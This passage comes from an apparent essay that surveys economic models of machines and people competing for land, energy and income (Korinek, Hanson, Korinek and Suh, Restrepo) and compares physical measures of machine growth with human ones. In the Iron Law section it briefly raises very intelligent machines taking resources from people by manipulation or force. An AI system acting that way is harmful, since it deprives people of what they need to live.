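The shift in spending also slows growth, because the growth rate of total consumption is an average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending. If productivity grows by 10% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts, the average is 5.5% when spending is equally divided, but 1.9% when information takes only a tenth of spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that whatever is essential but hard to improve may hold back growth. They also show that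 capital's share of income can stay well below 100% even when machines do nearly everything.

Computing is the best available illustration. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that a computer chip has 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. They also show that the share of income in the United States private business sector that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%. Nordhaus finds a different trend in consumer spending, where the share going to computers rose from about 2.0% in 2000 to about 2.6% a decade later. On either measure, the share moved by less than two percentage points while the quantity of computing grew enormously. Most income still goes elsewhere, even though machines already do almost all of the world's arithmetic.

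Jones explains this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) by noting that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, because output depends on the scarcest of them. They estimate that software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and that making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ were 0.5.

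Jones and Tonetti say that the falling income share of computers is exactly what we would expect with an elasticity below 1. The direction fits, but the size of the fall suggests that other factors also affected the share. If, for example, the effective quantity of computing had grown 20 percentage points a year faster than all other inputs over the past 25 years, a fall in its income share from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply an elasticity (σ) of about 0.93. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, and at that value the share would have fallen below 0.0001%.

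They attribute the difference to firms using machines for more tasks when machines are cheap. Better machines lower capital's share of income if the set of automated tasks is fixed, but automating new tasks raises it, and the two effects have roughly offset each other over the long run. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, capital would have earned almost none of the private business sector's income in 2023, rather than the 42% it did earn.

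That estimate is fragile because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people in productivity growth drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. But the basic mechanism, which matters for the takeover argument, does not depend on the exact figure. Where σ is below 1, machines cannot gain income share just by becoming more numerous, and they have to keep moving into work that people used to do.

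### What the arithmetic assumes

Both formulas assume constant growth rates, but if several kinds of machine grow at different constant rates, their total does not grow at a constant rate. Suppose that people hold a constant 80 units of a resource. Machines hold 20 units, of which 19 grow by 1% a year and one grows by 20%. The machine total grows by about 2% at first, and a forecaster who extended that rate would expect machines to hold half the resource in about 71 years. They would reach half in 20 years, because the fast-growing kind, though small at first, soon makes up most of the machine total.

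The rates can also depend on one another. In Nordhaus's simulation, part of output goes into building more machines, which raise output further, so the gap widens over time. The gap can narrow if machines depend on human customers whose incomes have stopped growing.

The formulas also assign every unit to one of two stocks, M or H. This is reasonable for electricity, since a data centre and a kitchen have separate meters. It is less reasonable for thinking done by a person with a computer, when neither could have produced the result alone. Any rule for dividing the credit will affect the starting share, and probably the gap in growth rates too, since the computer's contribution changes with each new model.

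The assumption of a single σ is the hardest to defend. Trammell and Korinek warn that the elasticity may change over time, or may be high while labour is plentiful and low once labour is scarce. In that case the machine income share could rise for decades and then fall, even if the growth gap stayed the same. Jones and Tonetti report that most published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but these cover all capital, including office buildings and lorries. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that an estimate this broad may differ greatly from the elasticity within a firm or industry, and is of little use for judging AI in particular.

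Jones and Tonetti's own model has two elasticities. Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does all of it. Between tasks, the elasticity is low, because good accounting cannot make up for a missing delivery. The long-run result depends on how many tasks machines eventually take over. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, describes three outcomes. If people always keep a fixed fraction of tasks, capital's income share falls to zero. If the human fraction shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share can stay near one third. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines take over every task.

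The first of these outcomes is the strangest for the takeover argument, because machines could do 95% of all tasks and produce ever more while nearly all income went to the people doing the other 5%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones does and therefore predicts faster growth. On that view, a low elasticity between tasks would not protect workers for long, since machines would soon do the scarce tasks too.

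## Economic models of humans and machines sharing resources

The formulas for the machine share take the growth rates of machines and people as given. But when both need the same land and energy, growth in one can slow growth in the other. Several economists have built models that include this competition. In some, wages rise forever, and in others they collapse until people can no longer live on them. The models share much of their mathematics, so most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions about land, tasks and ownership.

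### Korinek's absorption model

Economists usually treat people as agents, who work and consume, and machines as objects, which people buy and use. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek proposed describing both in the same terms. He set out the model in slides for talks in 2018 and 2019, and the slides state its main results without proofs.

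In this model, people and machines both supply work, and both absorb resources. Absorption is Korinek's word for everything they use up to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. A person's food and schooling count, and so do a data centre's electricity and replacement chips. If each unit of type i (human or machine) absorbs an amount xᵢ in one period, the number of units in the next period is

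Lᵢ(next) = Gᵢ(xᵢ) × Lᵢ

Gᵢ is the growth function. When it equals 1, numbers stay constant, and the absorption at which this happens is the subsistence need, sᵢ. The two populations compete because everything they absorb has to come out of the same output:

Xₕ + Xₘ = Y = F(Lₕ, Lₘ, T)

Xₕ and Xₘ are the total amounts that people and machines absorb. T is a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy, so each extra worker or machine adds less to output than the one before.

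Machines don't need desires to absorb resources, and Korinek (2018) notes in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that they don't need consciousness either. The equations can also describe companies, or people who spend heavily on enhancing themselves.

Korinek then asks which combinations of people and machines an economy could sustain indefinitely. In a steady state, everyone absorbs exactly their subsistence need, so sₕLₕ + sₘLₘ = Y. The frontier consists of the steady states in which it is impossible to support more people without having fewer machines, or the reverse. He works through a simple case in symbols:

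Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

Aₕ and Aₘ measure how productive each person and each machine is. The model adds human and machine work together, so machines can do anything that people can. Suppose that T = 1, α = 0.5 and Aₕ = 1, and that each person or machine needs one unit of output to survive. Output is then the square root of the total amount of work.

Without machines, this economy supports one person, who produces and consumes one unit of output. Half of that unit is a wage, equal to the rate at which extra work would add to output, and the other half is rent on the land. The first machines would each add output at a rate of 0.5 × Aₘ and use one unit in upkeep, so they are worth having only once Aₘ exceeds 2.

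At Aₘ = 4, people who own all the land gain by adding machines until the last one only just pays for its own upkeep. Korinek calls this point the human maximum, because no other steady state supports more people. The table compares it with other steady states:

| Steady state | People | Machines | Output | Wage per person | People's share of land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
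| Human maximum | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 | 100% |
| An intermediate point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 | 56% |
| Machine maximum | 0 | 4 | 4 | – | 0% |

Machines allow the economy to support a third more people, but they halve the wage. When the human population is at its maximum, wages cover only a quarter of what a person needs, and land rent covers the rest. Korinek suggests that either people own the machines as well as the land, or the machines are "emancipated but broke", because they earn exactly what they need for upkeep.

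In the rows of the table below the human maximum, machines receive a growing share of the land rent and use it to support more machines. At the machine maximum, four machines produce four units and consume all four. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand. Machines today depend on human customers, but the model shows that this is because of who owns things now, not because an economy requires it.

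### The Iron Law and its exceptions

Korinek next returns to the general model, with many goods and any production function, and lets machines become ever more productive. His Iron Law of Population states that the number of people and the marginal product of their work both fall to zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- People remain at the human maximum, which he equates with machines having no property rights.
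- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into what people consume.
- Human work is essential for making something that machines cannot do without.

Machines that ran on sunlight in orbit and needed no farmland would meet the condition about fixed factors, as long as people needed nothing else the machines used. The condition about essential work would hold if every chip factory needed human technicians, but only until someone automated those technicians' jobs.

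Property rights protect the size of the human population better than they protect wages. In the numerical example, the wage at the maximum human population is 1/Aₘ. When Aₘ reaches 100, the economy can support about 25 people, but each earns only 0.01 in wages and needs another 0.99 in income from rent.

The example also suggests that rising machine productivity alone would not drive human numbers to zero. If people kept only half the land, about 19 of them could still live on the rent at Aₘ = 100, compared with 25 if they owned all of it. Human numbers fall to zero only if people's share of the land shrinks faster than machine productivity grows. Korinek gives several reasons why people might lose their land. Machines could accumulate property because they are more productive or more patient than people, and very intelligent machines could also extract resources by manipulation or force.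 The slides do not estimate how fast people would lose land, so the Iron Law gives no timetable for the decline in human numbers.

A more obvious objection is that people no longer multiply whenever they have more to eat. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that they do, and that population grows until the food supply limits it. But birth rates in rich countries are low even though people there absorb far more than they need to survive. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) includes a version of the model in which the human population grows at a fixed rate as long as people have enough to live on. Higher incomes then do not raise the number of people, but incomes below subsistence still reduce it, and the Iron Law depends only on that reduction.

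Korinek considers three policies for avoiding the outcome: paying everyone a regular subsistence income, reserving some property for people, and steering technology in a direction that helps them. The first two guarantee people part of the output whatever their work is worth.

### Who receives the gains from land

Korinek studied the same problem with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. They assumed that machine labour could replace human labour perfectly and asked who would benefit. *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (Korinek, 2018) summarises their results. If everything except human labour can be produced in greater quantity, machines accumulate without limit and the economy keeps growing. Labour's share of income falls to zero, but workers are not necessarily worse off. If production also needs land or another fixed factor, its owners ultimately receive all the gains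 from the new technology, and workers lose.

The earlier example shows this if the population stays at one person. When machines with Aₘ = 4 arrive, the economy adds them until output reaches 2, and their upkeep uses 0.75 of that. The wage falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while land rent rises from 0.5 to 1. People as a group therefore receive 1.25 instead of 1. But if one group does all the work and another owns all the land, the workers lose half their income.

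A tax on land could make up for the loss. In this example, it would have to take 0.25 from landowners who have gained 0.5. Taxes on most things discourage people from producing them, but a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) propose this kind of compensation in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They argue that, under plausible conditions, a government could levy such taxes even if machines came to dominate labour. They do not establish that a government would choose to do so.

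They also consider two scenarios in which intelligence goes far beyond the human level, described in an article from the Darden School of Business, where Korinek taught. In the first, the richest people enhance themselves until they are effectively a separate species. In the second, autonomous machines separate from humanity. In both, ordinary people compete for scarce resources with a more productive group, which commands a growing share, and most of them fall below subsistence as a result. The first scenario displaces ordinary people just as thoroughly as the second, though it involves no machine takeover in the usual sense.

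### Hanson's two phases

Machines have mostly raised wages so far, so any model in which they lower wages needs a reason for the change. The economist Robin Hanson gave one around the turn of the century in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his account, jobs complement one another, so a computer that does one job well makes people in other jobs more valuable, but it also replaces the people who used to do that job. Wages rise while computers do few jobs, because the first effect is larger, but they can fall once computers do most jobs.

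His simplest model has the production function

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. Labour, L, is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first, such machines would cost more than the income they could produce, so nobody builds any, and wages rise with output per person. As computer prices fall, intelligent machines eventually become worth building. Wages then fall about as fast as computer prices, because human workers have to compete with these machines.

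Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that the population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years. Before intelligent machines arrive, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. Growth jumps because labour, which has a weight of 0.25 in production, now improves as fast as computers do, instead of growing only as fast as the population. The number of workers, almost all of them machines, then grows at about 80% a year, which is the growth rate of output plus the rate at which computer prices fall.

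Wages that halve every two years would fall to about 3% of their starting level in a decade. Hanson accepts that they might fall below what a person needs to survive. People's total income could still rise quickly if they kept a constant fraction of the capital and of the machines' earnings. Wages could also keep rising if people valued services that only people can provide. If such work kept a weight of 0.05 in production, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would rise with output per person.

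In the simplest model, machines become able to do every human job at once. Hanson therefore builds a second version with a continuous range of jobs, in which people have a larger advantage over computers in some than in others. Computers first take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, then gradually move up the range. The change can still be fast. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter of the way up. Computers could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years if their prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year.

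Hanson calls his estimates conservative, mainly because he assumes that faster economic growth does not speed up technological progress. When he lets technology improve with production experience, automating just under 4% of labour's weight cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. With slightly more automation, growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. This result is better evidence that growth models are very sensitive to small changes than that growth will actually explode.

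His assumption about computer prices was less conservative. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance for a given price fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. If prices fell by only 8% a year, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 3% before the transition and 14% after it, which is still a dramatic change but far below 45%. He also cited his own projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one or two years. That date has passed, and the economy is growing far more slowly than that.

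### The race between automation and capital

In Hanson's model, wages can rise for a long time before they fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when wages would start to fall and whether they have to fall at all. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can.

They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs for each. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially over time. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

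As long as human-only tasks are plentiful, workers are scarce and earn more than a unit of capital does. Once there are more workers than those tasks need, some go back to doing automated tasks alongside machines. A worker there produces no more than a unit of capital, so all wages fall to what a unit of capital earns. This happens when the ratio of automated to human-only tasks reaches the ratio of capital to labour. If the economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, workers lose their advantage when half of all tasks are automated. If it has ten times as much capital as labour, they keep it until about 91% are automated.

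Wages start falling before this point. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are very hard to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Rising wages early in automation are therefore weak evidence about later wages.

More capital delays the fall, because it makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the parameter values they use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Suppose there is always some human-only work left, but that it shrinks by a constant percentage each year:

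- If it shrinks by less than 9% a year, wages grow forever, at twice the rate of automation. Faster automation is good for workers in this range.
- If it shrinks by between 9% and 18% a year, wages still grow forever, but more slowly than output.
- If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

The paper states that the labour share tends to one in the middle range. This looks like a slip, because wages that grow more slowly than output must eventually become a negligible part of it.

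If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh think such a limit is plausible because human brains have finite computing power. In their model, wages can keep rising forever only if human work is endlessly complex or society reserves some of it for people.

They simulate four scenarios. When human-only tasks shrink by 1% a year, output and wages both grow by roughly 2%, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. When machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little at first, then collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The wage in these simulations starts at about 1.4 units and ends at 0.5, little more than a third of its original level, while the economy grows by 18% a year.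 In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on the remaining tasks. Wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again.

These results change when Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, minerals that nobody can produce more of. Wages then fall to the level of the return on capital, even if some tasks are never automated. The minerals limit how much capital is worth accumulating, so saving eventually stops and automation outpaces capital accumulation. As an illustration, in the scenario of slow, steady automation with a tenth of income going to the minerals, wages peak after about 10 years and workers lose their advantage over machines after 25.

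Automating research has the opposite effect. If machines improve technology as well as produce goods, a machine's earnings rise, and so does the wage of a worker who is worth no more than a machine. In a version without a fixed factor, output and wages both become infinite within a finite time. Korinek and Suh don't take this literally. They expect fixed factors to eventually limit both production and research, but they leave it to others to model both effects together, so it is unclear how long wages could rise before fixed factors held them back.

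They also consider a government that cares only about wages. In the scenario where machines could otherwise do everything within 20 years, it could keep wages rising by holding back automation at the right point. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could have had.

### Restrepo's optimistic result

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also assumes that computers will be able to do all economically valuable work, but reaches a more favourable conclusion about wages. His model separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to expand and may include crafts, hospitality and live performance. As computing becomes abundant, machines take on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary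 work.

Once this has happened, output becomes a sum in which human work counts as a certain amount of extra computing. If all work is bottleneck work, it is

Y = A × (Q + total human work in units of computing)

Most workers earn the value of the computing needed to replace them. People who do supplementary work earn less, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their jobs. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and the labour share falls towards zero as the economy's stock of computing grows.

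The figures Restrepo cites suggest this limit is some way off. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain performs, today's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. To match a population of eight billion, computing would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8 million-fold, which would take about 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second. Human work would then be a vanishingly small part of the total.

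He nevertheless shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without any automation. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they had produced before automation. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to the wages it had been paying them. If those wages were lower than the value of what the group produced in the zone, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the wages must be at least as high as the value of what the group produced before automation.

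The proof assumes that production uses only computing and human work. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if other inputs are scarce, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem and give rare earth minerals as an example. Restrepo answers that machines would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents combined would still rise even if they did not. In the one-person example, the combined total does rise, from 1 to 1.25, but wages fall by half, so his answer is reassuring mainly for people who own some land.

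Thompson and colleagues also point out that he compares full automation with no automation. Workers already benefit from partial automation, and it is unclear whether full automation would make them better off. They add that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to change how income is distributed, in which case workers might not be paid what their work adds to output.

How wages change on the way to full automation also depends on what is holding automation back. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Machines could take a long time to become cheap enough to replace people. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which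 estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The models agree more about machines than about people. Machines come to do most of the work in nearly all of them, but wages can go in any direction:

| Model | Work left only to people | Fixed factor | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek, simple case | None | Land | Fall towards zero as machines improve |
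| Hanson | None | None named | Fall with computer prices |
| Hanson, with personal services | A constant part | None named | Rise with output per person |
| Korinek and Suh, complex tasks without limit | A part that shrinks slowly | None | Rise forever |
| Korinek and Suh, limited complexity | None | None | Fall to what a machine earns |
| Korinek and Suh, with minerals | A part that shrinks slowly | Minerals | Rise, then fall to the return on capital |
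| Restrepo | Possibly some supplementary work | None | Level off at the value of the computing saved |

Hanson and Restrepo both tie wages to the cost of a replacement machine, and neither names an input in fixed supply, but wages keep falling in Hanson's model and level off in Restrepo's. Hanson's machine workers multiply much faster than the factories, roads and other capital they work with, so each additional worker has less to use and adds less to output. In Restrepo's model, computing can replace every other input, so shortages of those inputs don't reduce what additional computing adds to output. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour, which is a much stronger assumption than that AI can do every job.

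Human-only work protects wages only when the economy cannot easily do without it. Restrepo's supplementary work may stay in human hands indefinitely, but its pay is capped because computers could do it if it became expensive. In the version of Hanson's model with personal services, pay has no such cap because customers refuse machines at any price. Restrepo doubts that they would keep refusing forever, and asks whether a parent would insist on a human doctor if a machine could give a sick child far better care. Thompson and colleagues argue the opposite for sport, since much of its value comes from watching people struggle and succeed.

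Restrepo also disagrees with Korinek and Suh about whether automated research makes growth explode. In Restrepo's model, the stock of computing grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, so automated research raises the growth rate without making it accelerate. In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy invests the extra output in more machines, which do more research, which raises output again. Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo for leaving out how the economy produces its computing. Including it could produce the feedback that Korinek and Suh describe, or it could show that computing becomes too expensive to keep expanding.

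None of the models explains who will own the land and the machines. In defending his result about wages and land rents, Restrepo assumes that people will keep owning land, just as they own their labour. In Hanson's model, people gain if they keep a constant fraction of capital, and in Korinek's they survive if machines never take over the land. Since wages eventually fall or level off in most of these models, people's living standards depend largely on the property they are assumed to own at the start.

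## Physical measures of machine growth

In all of these models, much depends on how fast machines accumulate compared with people. Tyler wanted to measure this in physical units because he sees machines and people as competing for matter and energy. Scientists have since published several data series close to the measure he wanted, mostly for other purposes, but these differ widely on how far machine growth has progressed.

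### Weighing the machines

Tyler rejects intelligence tests as a measure of machine progress. He thinks it unfair to test machines on human abilities because engineers build them to be good at what people do badly, such as arithmetic. He expects that comparing the cost of constructing machines and humans would appeal to economists, but he prefers to compare weight because it seems easier to calculate.

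He would weigh only the parts that sense, process and act, but he admits that some of these are hard to separate from structure, and that the line between a computer's processor and its storage is unclear. He also suggests weighing inherited information by comparing the nucleic acids of living things with the physical material that holds human culture. In 2009 he judged nature to be ahead on every measure.

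A reader on an internet forum gave Tyler a harder case, a company with about 300 people and 2,500 computers that worked all night, and asked whether it was 90% machine. Tyler replied that it was not, because he would weigh the working parts. Simply counting people and computers gives a machine share of 89%. If we weigh only the parts that process information, the 300 brains come to about 420 kg. If each computer contains 200 g of circuit boards, the boards weigh 500 kg in total and the machine share is 54%. If we count only the silicon, at perhaps 5 g per computer, the total is 12.5 kg and the share is 3%. Adding muscles and motors would lower the machine share further, since an office computer has few moving parts apart from its fan. Tyler's answer is probably right, but his rule leaves a lot of room to choose which parts to weigh.

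### Human-made mass and living mass

The best-known series measures the mass of everything people have made, including structures. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) compared the mass of human-made objects still in use with that of all living things. They calculated the mass of objects from records of how much concrete, gravel, brick, metal and other material enters use each year and how much leaves as waste, and the mass of living things from forest inventories, satellite measurements and 15 computer models of vegetation. Each total came to about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry weight, and they estimated that human-made mass would overtake living mass in 2020, give or take six years.

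In 1900, human-made mass was 3% of living mass. It has recently doubled about every 20 years, or grown 3.5% a year, while living mass has changed little. If both trends continued, human-made mass would reach 90% of the combined total, the level Tyler asked his viewers about, in around 2083.

The crossover year depends heavily on what one counts. Elhacham and colleagues recalculated it under several definitions:

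| Definition | Crossover year |
|---|---|
| Adding soil and rock moved by mining, construction and dredging | 1975 |
| Adding the carbon dioxide that people have put into the air | 1996 |
| Adding demolished and discarded objects | 2013 |
| Counting crops and farm trees as human-made | 2014 |
| Main definition | 2020 |
| Weighing living things with their water, and adding discarded objects | 2031 |
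| Weighing living things with their water | 2037 |

Moving people from the living side to the human-made side makes no visible difference, because they account for only 0.01% of living mass.

Very little of this mass is machinery, which is a more serious problem for the takeover argument. Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues estimate in *Delineating the Technosphere* (2024) that about half of it is buildings and a third is transport infrastructure. Objects that can move or be moved make up less than 2%, or about 17 billion tonnes. Land vehicles account for roughly 3 billion tonnes of that, and manufacturing equipment and construction equipment for about 2 billion each. The rest includes furniture, clothing and books. Most of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

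Even so, they allow a rough check of Tyler's verdict on actuators. If a fifth of the weight of vehicles and heavy equipment is engines, motors and moving tools, those actuators weigh about 1.4 billion tonnes. All the animals on Earth weigh about 20 billion tonnes, including water, so if a third of that is muscle, it outweighs the actuators by nearly five to one. Most of that muscle belongs to insects, crustaceans and fish, however. The muscles of 8 billion people weigh only about 0.15 billion tonnes, so the actuators would already outweigh them about nine to one. Tyler's verdict holds when machines are compared with all animals, but probably not when they are compared with people, whom machines would displace in his argument.

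The weight of human-made objects per person has risen from about 18 tonnes to 140 tonnes over the past century. If the average person weighs 50 kg, objects already made up more than 99% of the combined weight of people and objects a century ago, so a civilisation that was 99% machine by this measure would not be new.

A series for machinery alone would be more useful. Researchers have often overlooked machinery and equipment, although only buildings and infrastructure contain more metal. The *Database* from BOKU, a university in Vienna, separates machinery from buildings, infrastructure and short-lived products for 177 countries from 1900 to 2016. It could provide the growth rate Tyler needed, although it includes the weight of a crane's frame as well as its motor.

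Energy use is a closer measure of the competition for resources that Tyler describes. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that human technology converts about 20 terawatts, roughly half the rate at which land plants store energy in new growth above ground. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use 0.8 terawatts, and technology accounts for about 96% of the combined total. Yet few people feel displaced by technology, since much of the energy heats their homes and moves them around.

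Galbraith and colleagues also explain how human-made mass could grow so much faster than the population. Excavators, cement works and railways help people build more excavators, cement works and railways. A termite mound helps termites survive but does not help them build the next mound, so the mass of mounds stays tied to the mass of termites. This explanation supports the first step of Tyler's argument, although people must still help build and maintain the machines, and the growth rate depends on what societies decide to build.

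### Stored data and DNA

Books and chromosomes are easier to compare in bytes than by weight. *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) estimated that the world stored 5 zettabytes (5 × 10²¹ bytes) of digital information in 2014, by extrapolating from earlier measurements that showed growth of 30–38% a year.

For living things, they used the total from *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, which is based on the genome sizes and total mass of different groups of organisms. The total is 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs. One byte can encode four base pairs, so this is about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes, or 2.6 quadrillion times as much as all digital storage held.

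Gillings and colleagues expected digital storage to catch up with DNA in about 110 years, which requires growth at the top of their range. At 30% a year it would take 135 years, so their figures imply that machines would reach half of the combined total between 2124 and 2149. The DNA total is a lower bound, but a true figure ten times larger would delay the date by only seven to nine years.

The comparison counts every copy, which affects the result far more than any error in the total. Storing each living person's genome once would take about 10¹⁹ bytes, and digital storage in 2014 was 500 times larger. But nearly every cell in a human body carries the same genome, and if we count all those copies, machines fall far behind. UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future* quotes figures by Hilbert and a colleague, Priscila López, which put the DNA in one adult at about 10²³ bits, some 40 times as much as all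 the world's devices stored in 2007. Digital storage is full of copies too, such as the same film or program on millions of devices, so neither total measures how much distinct information there is.

Bytes also differ in usefulness. The largest known plant and animal genomes contain much of what it takes to grow the organism, and would take up about 30 gigabytes. Videos could fill twice that space on an ordinary 2015 smartphone.

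Readers can also easily confuse stored data with generated data. *The Essential Component in DNA-Based Information Storage System* cites an estimate of 2,837 exabytes (2.8 zettabytes) of digital data in 2012. The paper cites two estimates of the world's storage capacity, published about a year earlier, of only 264 and 295 exabytes. Most data vanish soon after a device produces them. *In-vitro validated methods for encoding digital data in deoxyribonucleic acid (DNA)* cites a projection of 175 zettabytes of digital data by 2025. Adding that figure to the end of a series on storage could exaggerate growth, because it is a projection of data volume, not a measurement of stored data.

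Digital storage would overtake the capacity of human brains much earlier than it would overtake that of DNA. Gillings and colleagues put the storage capacity of a human brain at about 10¹² bytes. In 2014 there were about 0.7 × 10¹² bytes of digital storage per person, or 41% of brain and digital storage combined. At the growth rates they report, that share would have passed half within two years.

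Big Think reports an estimate, based on internet traffic, that human technology transmits about 10¹⁴ bits per second, less than a billionth of what living things transmit. By the same calculation, technology would overtake life in 2113. To close a billionfold gap in about 90 years, transmission by technology would have to sustain growth of at least 23% a year, continuously compounded.

Machines reached half of the total around 2015, or will reach it in 2113 or some time after 2124, depending on which information one counts. Tyler's argument is about who does productive work, which none of these totals measures. The comparison with brains comes closest, but it counts stored information, which does no work until something reads it.

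### Robots, AI chips and electricity

Robots are closer to the popular idea of a machine takeover than concrete or stored videos are. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reported in 2025 that factories had about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the world's population at 8.2 billion, with growth of just under 0.9% a year. That is about 1,760 people for every industrial robot, but the number of robots grew about eight percentage points faster than the population.

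A count of robots gives the same weight to a small arm that packs chocolates and one that lifts car bodies. It also leaves out dishwashers, lorries and cash machines, which do work that people used to do but are not industrial robots. The growth rate is informative about factories, but the share of 0.06% means almost nothing, because one robot may replace several workers or none.

The UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Tyler pointed out that a shrinking population would widen the growth gap. On these projections, an end to population growth would add less than one percentage point to the gap. That matters for human-made mass, which grows by 3.5% a year, but hardly at all for computing.

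Computing capacity for AI has grown much faster than the other measures in this section. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in early 2026 that the world's installed capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. It estimated that the total was equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total capacity was about 1.5 × 10²² operations per second.

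To turn this into a share of the world's thinking, we need to know how many operations a brain performs. Gillings and colleagues give a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ per second, and Restrepo's range goes up to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the chips match between 15,000 and 15 million brains, or at most 0.2% of the world's population.

Any such conversion is also a doubtful measure of thought. Hilbert and López estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, which would make them equal to between 6 and 6,400 brains. Yet those computers did calculations every day that no group of 6,400 people could have done, while being unable to do work such as running a village school. AI systems can now do a much wider range of work than computers could in 2007, which makes the comparison less absurd, but there is still no fixed number of chip operations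 that equals a human thought.

Electricity is a useful measure because meters record it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Their use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017, more than four times as fast as total electricity use. The IEA expected it to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly below 3% of the total. Gillings and colleagues had written in 2016 that data centres already used almost 3%, so definitions or estimates must differ considerably even for a metered quantity.

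The main difficulty is deciding what to count as human electricity use, since human bodies don't run on electricity and kettles, lifts and washing machines are machines too. The data-centre series therefore shows one kind of machine using more electricity relative to other kinds. It is a good measure of how much energy society allocates to computing, but it includes video streaming and online shopping as well as AI.

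### The growth gaps compared

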